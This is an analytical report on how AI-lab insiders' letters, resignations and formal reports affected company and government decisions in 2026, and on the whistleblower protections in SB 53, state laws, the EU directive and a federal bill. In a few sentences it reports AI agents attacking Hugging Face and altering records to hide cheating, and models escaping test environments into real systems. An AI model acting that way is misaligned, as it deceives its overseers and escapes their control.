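The signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing two military uses of AI. Within about two months, both companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models in classified work.

OpenAI acted first. Altman announced its agreement late on 27 February 2026, hours after the government had moved to cut off Anthropic and while people were still signing the letter. He said the agreement reflected the principles of no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These resemble the signers' limits, but "responsibility" is weaker than the oversight the signers had asked for, since a commander can be responsible for a strike that no person reviewed. After several days of criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement to say that its systems would not be intentionally used for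 domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

The letter deserves a little credit for the amendment. By 2 March, 96 OpenAI staff had signed it, which gave managers who need those people a reason to listen. But customers, journalists and lawyers were complaining about the same clause at the same time, and Altman had said before the deal that he shared Anthropic's limits. The letter had even less influence on the original agreement, because negotiators must have settled most of the terms before the signatures came in.

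The Google researchers who signed a letter to Sundar Pichai failed to prevent the company's agreement with the Pentagon. The Information reported in April 2026 that the agreement let the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. It reportedly included language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the military's decisions. Google's managers had partly given way over Project Maven in 2018, but this time they evidently thought they could disappoint their staff without serious consequences.

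On 9 March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. They signed for themselves and not for their employers. A court filing is more formal than an open letter, but it was not set up to hear the concerns of lab staff. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. She relied on the argument that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic's own lawyers had made that argument at length, so she would very likely have ruled the same way without the brief.

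### Washington's response to "Pacing the Frontier"

The US government appeared to respond to the July 2026 letter, which had asked it to help create tools for pacing automated AI research. On 4 August, a week after the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and accepted a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models.

The timing is misleading because officials had already been working on the framework for about two months. President Trump had ordered them to create it in June, Fortune (2026) reported. The letter's signers had referred to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", according to the text Mowshowitz reproduced. The government had also been holding models back before anyone signed. Nolan reported that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and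 that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it contained anything the signers had wanted.

Members of the administration also rejected the idea behind the letter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, Axios reported. Altman had told reporters in July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, according to Axios. Bessent's remark suggests those discussions had not persuaded everyone.

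The companies went further than the government did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace on Saturday 12 September, and that the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk backed him the same day. Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

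Amodei published the essay four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and six weeks after the letter, so supporters of either could claim credit for it. Its title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, nearly matches that of the letter, which he had signed. But he gave other reasons for writing it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！* (2026), he wrote that AI systems had been improving themselves much faster since the summer. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had worked together and some had altered records to hide their cheating.

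Both companies were also moving in this direction before Coxon resigned. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. OpenAI had paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face attack, and two days before Coxon's post its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Coxon may have brought the announcements forward by some weeks and probably made it harder for any rival to disagree, but he is unlikely to have changed what the executives believed.

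A few days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that turning agreement into practice was the difficult part. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's findings. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Until then it is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

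The accord does little to address the July letter, and on the day it was signed Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the accord as the US government's response to a series of safety failures. David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start".

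During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a week earlier, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, which is the nearest thing to an international step so far. Such a channel could help to contain an accident, but it can't be used to verify that either country has slowed down. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue from the weeks after the 28 July letter, already mentioned reports that the two governments planned to talk in September, so the letter probably had little to do with that plan. Trump also said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading".

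Companies also took some smaller steps. By late September they were discussing whether to audit one another, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that the company was "pacing our progress". He wanted confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". This is a rare case of an executive naming public fear as a reason for slowing down. Coxon and the July signers had contributed to that fear, though OpenAI's own agents had presumably contributed more.

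Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in September that technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI has voluntarily promised evaluators access, but it can withdraw that promise, so the promise will be worth less if the company keeps opposing laws that require audits.

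### The week after Coxon's post

Coxon's resignation got far more attention than any earlier one. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views the day after he published it. Lichtenberg compared it with Jan Leike's May 2024 post, which had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post, which reached roughly 1 million in 48 hours.

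X counts a view each time the post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views. Lichtenberg was therefore wrong to write of "over 100 million accounts". Many people will also have scrolled past the post without reading it. Still, no plausible correction for repeat views and non-readers would close a gap of nineteen to one.

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) counted dozens of members of Congress who had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Representative Ted Lieu had also pitched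 privately to House Democratic leaders.

The leaders who control the House timetable did very little. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign that they would use them for AI safety, though Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a bill on data centres. Several Democrats described AI safety as a matter for 2027, if they won a majority. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to back the select committee.

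The senior Democrat on one committee, who asked not to be named, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because its members could learn about AI so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to.

Coxon wasn't responsible for most of the bills that members were promoting that week, but did give the sponsors of two of these bills a reason to mention them again. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced their AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend work on models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety had listed both bills in the same issue as the summer's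 break-outs.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it later in September, and it has not become law. Lichtenberg describes Sanders as already working on legislation, so the post may have affected when the bill was introduced more than whether it was.

A clearer case is New York City, where the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo were also on the witness list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had ignored its requests. Menin's spokesperson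 said that the firm responded but probably wouldn't send anyone (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026).

Menin gave her reasons in a statement: "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI." She also invited current and former staff to come forward on the record or in confidence. She gave whistleblowers too much credit, since the summer's most alarming news had come from Hugging Face, which detected and announced the attack, and from the two labs, which reported on their own models. But her statement and her invitation to Coxon are good evidence that insiders influenced at least the form of the hearing.

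The New York City Council's AI hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon told the council that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Menin asked each company's representative to estimate the chance of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none was acceptable. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Menin called this "flippant at best". The companies got a cool reception overall, according to McDonough's *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (2026).

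Dwyer also said that developers should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Critics can now quote that statement against OpenAI because Dwyer made it at a hearing where the company had to answer questions it would rather have avoided.

At the time of the hearing, the council was considering several bills. Menin sponsored one that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay after reported violations. Others would require outside approval for some systems in the city and let people sue developers over certain harms. A city can regulate what companies sell or use within its limits, but it has little power over a training run in another state.

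Polls found that the public was worried about AI, but they don't establish that Coxon caused the worry. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll, ten days after the post, in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported another poll from the same week, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. But a survey published in June had already found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. These figures don't show that worry fell, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. Measuring the post's effect would require putting the same question to similar samples before and after 8 September.

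Earlier resignations had less visible effects. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee eleven days after Leike's posts in 2024, but announced it alongside the start of training for its next model and did not credit him. OpenAI kept its advertisements after Zoë Hitzig's essay. Sharma's letter prompted a few days of articles but no reported decision.

### Why this post and not the others

Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier warnings of this kind since 2023, from people more senior than Coxon. Several explanations for the difference fit the facts, and more than one may be true.

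Three colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon publicly, starting with Evan Hubinger about 80 minutes after the post. Reporters could then write about several insiders rather than one, as Solender did when he described what had alarmed Congress. Company officials also could not easily dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who had misunderstood his workplace. But the support can't explain how the post spread in its first hour, and nobody has published hourly view counts that would show whether it began spreading quickly before or after Hubinger's reply.

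The summer's incidents gave readers a reason to believe him. PBS noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real systems. By September 2026 readers knew of several models that their makers couldn't control, something they'd had to imagine when Leike resigned.

Lichtenberg gives most weight to the backlash against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies are building across the country. Opinion trackers found that the public turned against data centres in February and March 2026. On 18 July, protesters gathered at 142 events in 42 states. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. People who already resented these companies may have been quicker to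 believe that the companies were endangering them.

That is plausible, but the House leadership treated worries about electricity bills differently from worries about human extinction. Johnson scheduled a vote on data centres, an issue on which members hear from angry constituents, but none on the danger that Coxon described. The backlash may have helped Coxon's post to spread without giving legislators much reason to act on it.

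The July letter shows that incidents and resentment were not enough by themselves. Its signers, who included chief scientists, published it a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when most of the public already opposed data centres, yet the response was much smaller. Pachocki's essay is an even closer comparison. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published it two days before Coxon's post, but Solender dates the alarm in Congress from Coxon's post.

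Some of the difference must lie in the message. Pachocki wrote about alignment and monitoring, and the July signers asked for "technical and governance tools". Coxon wrote that AI's own builders feared it could kill everyone, and he had just quit over it, which a reporter can explain in one sentence. He also posted in a week when AI was already in the news, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the Thursday before and announced a proof of one of mathematics' most famous open problems the day he posted.

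Luck may account for much of the rest. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which people find a danger more believable because they keep hearing about it, then talk about it, which makes it more believable to others. Some join in because they are persuaded, and others because they don't want to seem indifferent.

A related model, the information cascade, shows how little evidence such agreement can rest on. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning. Each has a private hunch that is right two times in three and can see what the earlier people decided. If the first two believe the warning, a third person with the opposite hunch sees two decisions against her one hunch, so she sensibly goes along with them. The fourth person can't learn anything about her hunch from her decision, so he is in the same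 position she was. A million people can end up agreeing based on two hunches, and both hunches will be wrong one time in nine.

Real readers are less isolated than the model assumes, and some of those who endorsed Coxon, such as Hubinger, had their own evidence and weren't copying a crowd. The model is more useful for explaining why nearly identical posts can have such different audiences, since a few early shares by well-known accounts may determine which one spreads. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 115 million views are no reason to think Coxon more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

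A cascade would also explain why the attention led to so little legislation. Politicians can satisfy a sudden surge of concern with a statement, and if they expect the concern to fade, they have little reason to use scarce floor time on a bill. A hearing takes more effort than a statement, but Menin arranged one within a month because she controlled her council's calendar.

### The cases compared

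The ratings below reflect how many of the four tests each effect passes. Evidence is strong when the timing fits, the people who acted gave the warning as a reason, and little suggests they would have done the same anyway. It is weak when little more than the timing fits.

| Case | Levels reached | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked OpenAI exit papers, May 2024 | Attention, company decision | Strong. OpenAI reversed itself within days, and it said in late 2025 that the change still held. |
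| Jan Leike's resignation, May 2024 | Attention, perhaps a company decision | Weak for the board's safety committee, which OpenAI did not connect with him. |
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | Attention, political agenda, perhaps law | Moderate for the agenda, since California's experts cited it. Weak for SB 53, whose author had proposed similar protections before. |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | Attention | No reported effect beyond news coverage. |
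| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Attention, perhaps a company decision | Weak for OpenAI's amended contract. Google went against the signers. |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Attention, political agenda, perhaps company decisions | Weak beyond attention. Officials and executives were already discussing the pace of AI, and the government has not granted the request. |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Attention, political agenda, perhaps company decisions | Strong for attention and for his part in the New York hearing, moderate for the reaction in Congress, weak for the labs' promises to slow down. |

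## Formal reporting routes and how they compare

A formal report may reach only two or three people, but dealing with it is part of their job. None of the people who saw Jacob Coxon's post, which had more than 115 million views, had a duty to act on it. Recipients of formal reports range from the employee's own manager to regulators and legislators. Those further from the company tend to be more independent of it and to know less about its models.

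### From the manager to the legislature

An employee can tell her manager that a safety test looks inadequate without having to prove it. He can check the facts the same day and may be able to extend the test himself. But he may also have approved the test, and he influences her pay. Unless she puts her concern in writing, the company may have no record of it.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues probably can't tell who is right, and some may keep their own objections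 to themselves.

An employee who uses a hotline reports a concern to someone outside her line of management, usually in the legal or compliance department. The employee can often stay anonymous and normally needs only an honest belief that something is wrong. An investigator then decides whom to interview and what to recommend. One weakness is that a company's lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person who reports, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

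Directors can overrule every manager, so the board or its safety committee is the highest route inside a company. Boards seldom set a standard of proof for staff who write to them. But boards meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the managers a report may criticise. Writing to directors isn't necessarily safe either. Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI reprimanded him for sending them his memo on security.

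A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but it usually needs reason to suspect that the company broke a law it enforces. It may also receive more tips than it can handle. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. It cites critics who say that only 30 to 50 employees sift these tips, or about 500 to 830 tips each. The Institute for Law & AI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI.

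Legislators need the least evidence because they can't penalise a company themselves. A committee can hold a hearing, subpoena documents or change the law, though changing the law may take years. Submitting evidence to a committee that has asked for it is a formal report, but an informal conversation with one of its aides is an off-record briefing.

### What the labs' own policies promise

OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to become the second, and Anthropic published a policy in late 2025. AIWI noted that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had at that point published no policy or only fragments of one. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies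 also covered whistleblowing.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, lists AI safety concerns as a separate category and tells staff to report even if they aren't sure that what they saw amounts to misconduct. Contractors, however, must go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier companies. AIWI had given OpenAI detailed comments on the old version, so it was partly assessing changes it had asked for.

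In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Google an average of 4.9 out of 10 for the quality of its reporting policy, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three companies had different weaknesses. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible but 3 for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic scored 0 for accessibility and 10 for the range of people protected. These scores predate OpenAI's revision of its policy.

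A written policy also doesn't show what happens to reports. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison of six labs, found that none published outcomes, such as how many concerns staff raised and how many led to a change. When AIWI campaigned for labs to publish their policies, an unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

### SB 53 and its two kinds of report

California's SB 53 protects staff who report certain catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Its rules are much more generous to those who report violations.

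California's general whistleblower law, which predates SB 53, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with power to deal with it. SB 53 created new duties for AI companies, and staff can now report a breach of any of them under the same protection. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

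The California Legislature protected reports of dangers that break no law only when they come from a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks that this definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Someone who trains models, as Coxon did, could easily fall outside it. Contractors probably fall outside it too, even though labs often hire them to test models.

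The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and arise from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, a model must have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
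- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A model that criminals direct to attack hospitals wouldn't meet this definition, however many patients died.

A covered employee can report such a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate. The state's whistleblower hotline also accepts these reports. The law does not define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. Newspapers, non-profit groups and the public are not on the list, even when the danger is imminent.

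Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Every month they must tell the person who made a report what they are doing about it, and every quarter they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Sharing them with directors helps because managers usually control what boards hear. However, the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who sent a report, which may not be hard in a small team. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause to believe" what she reported, which is a higher standard.

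If a company punishes an employee who made a report, she has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This rule is useful in disputes such as the one over OpenAI's safety executive, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal. But child safety is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so a covered employee who raised that concern would need to allege a violation of law.

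Employees' lawsuits are a much stronger deterrent to retaliation than the state's fine. A court can order a company to stop retaliating and award legal fees to the employee. The fine is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue brings in about every ten and a half minutes.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, was also disappointed but credited the law with requiring a secure channel and notices telling staff their rights. "Illusion" seems too harsh a word when an employee reports that her company has broken its own safety framework, because the law does protect her. It more fairly describes what most staff get if they report a danger that breaks no law.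 From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of staff reports, which should give outsiders their first idea of how many people use the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 because it protects contractors and covers reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, serious harm to a single person can be enough. Illinois amended its general law, effective January 2025, to cover "substantial and specific" dangers as well.

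Lab employees in these states therefore don't have to rely on the new AI statutes for protection. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect in January 2027, mainly cover what companies must publish and report. They should help staff indirectly, because breaking either one will violate state law, and staff can report violations under the general laws. This is of little help to the many lab employees who work in California.

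### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects almost anyone who learns of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for potential whistleblowers that it also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Companies with 50 or more employees must have an internal reporting channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months. Staff can report to a national authority instead, or use both routes at once.

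The directive was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act explicitly from 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU amended the Act just before that date. Member states also apply the directive through their own laws, so anyone planning to rely on it would need to check the current position in their country first. Staff could already report some AI problems as breaches of consumer, product safety or data protection law. It is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, which are among the hardest for outsiders to see.

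Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. It protects an employee who has already reported a breach if nobody has taken adequate action within three months, or six in complex cases. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authority is colluding with the company. She may also reveal a trade secret if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. Member states have applied these rules differently, and some treat publication strictly as a last resort.

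The European AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. Staff can use its secure inbox to send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

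An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool if her company sells models in Europe. But the directive protects her from retaliation only if EU law governs her working relationship, which it normally doesn't under an American contract. AIWI suggests that some US insiders may qualify for SEC protection instead, and recommends that they see a lawyer before sending anything.

### The federal bill

Congress has been considering similar protection for the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had backed it, but in June 2026 Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed it as awaiting committee action.

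That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. Neither had become law, so lab staff still had no federal protection written for them.

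The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category is slightly narrower than the protection for any report of danger that summaries often describe, because the employee must reasonably believe that the response was inadequate. The bill does not set a threshold of 50 casualties.

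The bill would protect staff who report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or someone in the company who can act. An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice the pay she lost and her legal costs. Companies could not use contracts or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away. The bill would protect only a "lawful act", so it wouldn't help someone who broke into a colleague's account for evidence. It also wouldn't protect disclosures to journalists.

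| | Who can report | Must someone have broken a law? | Does it protect going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general law | Employees; for catastrophic dangers, only covered employees | No, for catastrophic dangers; otherwise yes | No |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | No | No |
| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection under EU law | Yes, or evaded its purpose | Sometimes |
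| Federal bill (not law by mid-October 2026) | Employees and contractors, current and former | No, if the company failed to respond properly to a danger | No |

Federal law could also weaken state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. California's staff protections might survive, depending on the final wording.

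### The 2024 complaint to the SEC

According to The Washington Post, whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate OpenAI agreements that allegedly required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to SEC awards. The exit release that Vox had published in May allowed disclosures to agencies, so the complaint about consent probably concerned other agreements.

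Obstructing reports to the SEC is itself illegal, so the whistleblowers didn't have to persuade the agency that AI is dangerous. They could also prove their case with contracts, without relying on testimony. Few complaints about AI safety will fit a regulator's powers so well.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected staff's right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms. That change came two months before the complaint, so the complaint didn't cause it. The SEC normally keeps an investigation confidential unless it brings a case, so its silence doesn't show whether it looked into the agreements.

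The complaint may have had more influence in Congress. Grassley publicly criticised OpenAI's agreements at the time and introduced his bill ten months later. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. But Grassley had championed whistleblowers for decades and might have written such a bill anyway.

### Evidence from other industries

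No one has published a comparable study of reporting inside AI labs, so the best evidence comes from outside them. Beri and Baker randomly chose 30 cases since 1970 from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 details. The whistleblowers came from 15 industries and were mostly American, with an average age of 45.

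Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had reported outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, including unjust dismissal in 20–30% of cases, and about half suffered career damage. These figures are given as ranges because some information is missing. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, although at least a third also had a grudge. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

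Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous and successful cases. This bias matters most for the move from internal to external reports. An employee whose manager quietly fixes the problem doesn't become a famous whistleblower, so the sample can't show how often internal reports work. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

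Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed records from a large supplier of hotline systems to US public companies. Companies whose staff reported more tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines afterwards. A busy hotline may be a good sign, because managers hear about problems early. But well-run companies may be better both at encouraging reports and at avoiding lawsuits, so the study doesn't prove that more reports prevent lawsuits.

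The findings on retaliation probably apply to labs fairly well, since they depend more on an employer's power over staff than on what it makes. The same is true of the findings on distrust. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on a report. The findings on hotlines are harder to apply to labs. Most hotlines handle matters such as harassment, theft and false accounts, which are clearly wrong and which senior managers may not know about. A lab's managers may already know that a test was short and disagree with the engineer about whether it matters.

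Anonymity may also be harder to keep at a lab. Half of the organisations in Beri and Baker's sample had more than about 38,000 employees, several times as many as Anthropic or OpenAI, and only a few people at a lab may know about a particular test.

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that pays informants a percentage of the penalties it collects, as the SEC does at rates of 10–30%. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000 per violation. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up equity worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty.

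### A safety test cut short

Suppose a large frontier developer in California has planned four weeks of tests to see whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The results look good after ten days, so managers end the tests and schedule the launch for nine days later. One of the testers thinks the canceled tests were the ones most likely to find a problem.

An employee who uses the company's anonymous channel to report that tests were stopped before a launch needs no proof and reveals nothing to outsiders. The company could restart the tests the next day. But the law requires only a monthly update, so she may hear nothing before the launch. If only six people ran the tests, her managers may also guess who complained.

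The strength of her case to California's attorney general depends mainly on the company's published framework. If the company promised four weeks of testing, stopping early is probably a violation that could bring a penalty. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, she has to rely on the rule about catastrophic danger. She is probably a covered employee, since testing is a way of assessing risk. But an unfinished test shows only that the company doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. She might do better to wait for the launch documents, because a claim that the company had completed its planned tests could be a materially false statement.

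No deadline requires the attorney general to act within nine days. The EU's tool is no faster, since the AI Office has seven working days to confirm receipt, and the model could come out before that period ends.

A journalist could publish before the launch if a colleague or a document confirmed the story, much as the Financial Times did with OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025. The company would then have to explain itself to customers while it could still delay the launch. But the tester would be leaking, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets wouldn't cover her. She would also need to withhold the test questions, since some might help an attacker.

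An open letter would take weeks to organise, and its signers couldn't describe this test without leaking too. They could ask every lab to commit to a minimum testing period, which might help with later models. If she resigned, she could publish a statement within hours. But if she left out confidential details, readers would learn only that she thinks the company is rushing, and she would no longer be there to see whether it finishes the tests.

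| | Legal protection | Likely speed | Evidence needed | Can it reach lawful but dangerous conduct? | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Good on paper | Days to months | An honest belief, though protection requires reasonable cause | Yes, if managers are willing | Very low |
| Regulator | Good for violations, narrow for dangers | Months or more | Reasonable cause to believe the report | Sometimes | Low |
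| Journalist | Almost none in the US, some in the EU | Days to weeks | A document or other sources | Yes | High |
| Open letter | Little, unless it concerns working conditions | Weeks | None for an opinion | Yes | Low |
| Resignation | Little | Hours | None, though details make it more convincing | Yes | Low, unless the statement includes confidential facts |

She would probably do best to use the internal channel at once and write to the attorney general a day or two later if nobody has restarted the tests. SB 53 doesn't require her to wait for the company to finish. Neither report is sure to stop the launch. If she is certain the danger is grave, she may reasonably decide that only publicity is quick enough.

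### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn signers objected that ordinary whistleblower laws cover only lawbreaking. Since 2024, legislators have protected some reports of dangers that involve no lawbreaking. They have also made some careless conduct unlawful by requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks.

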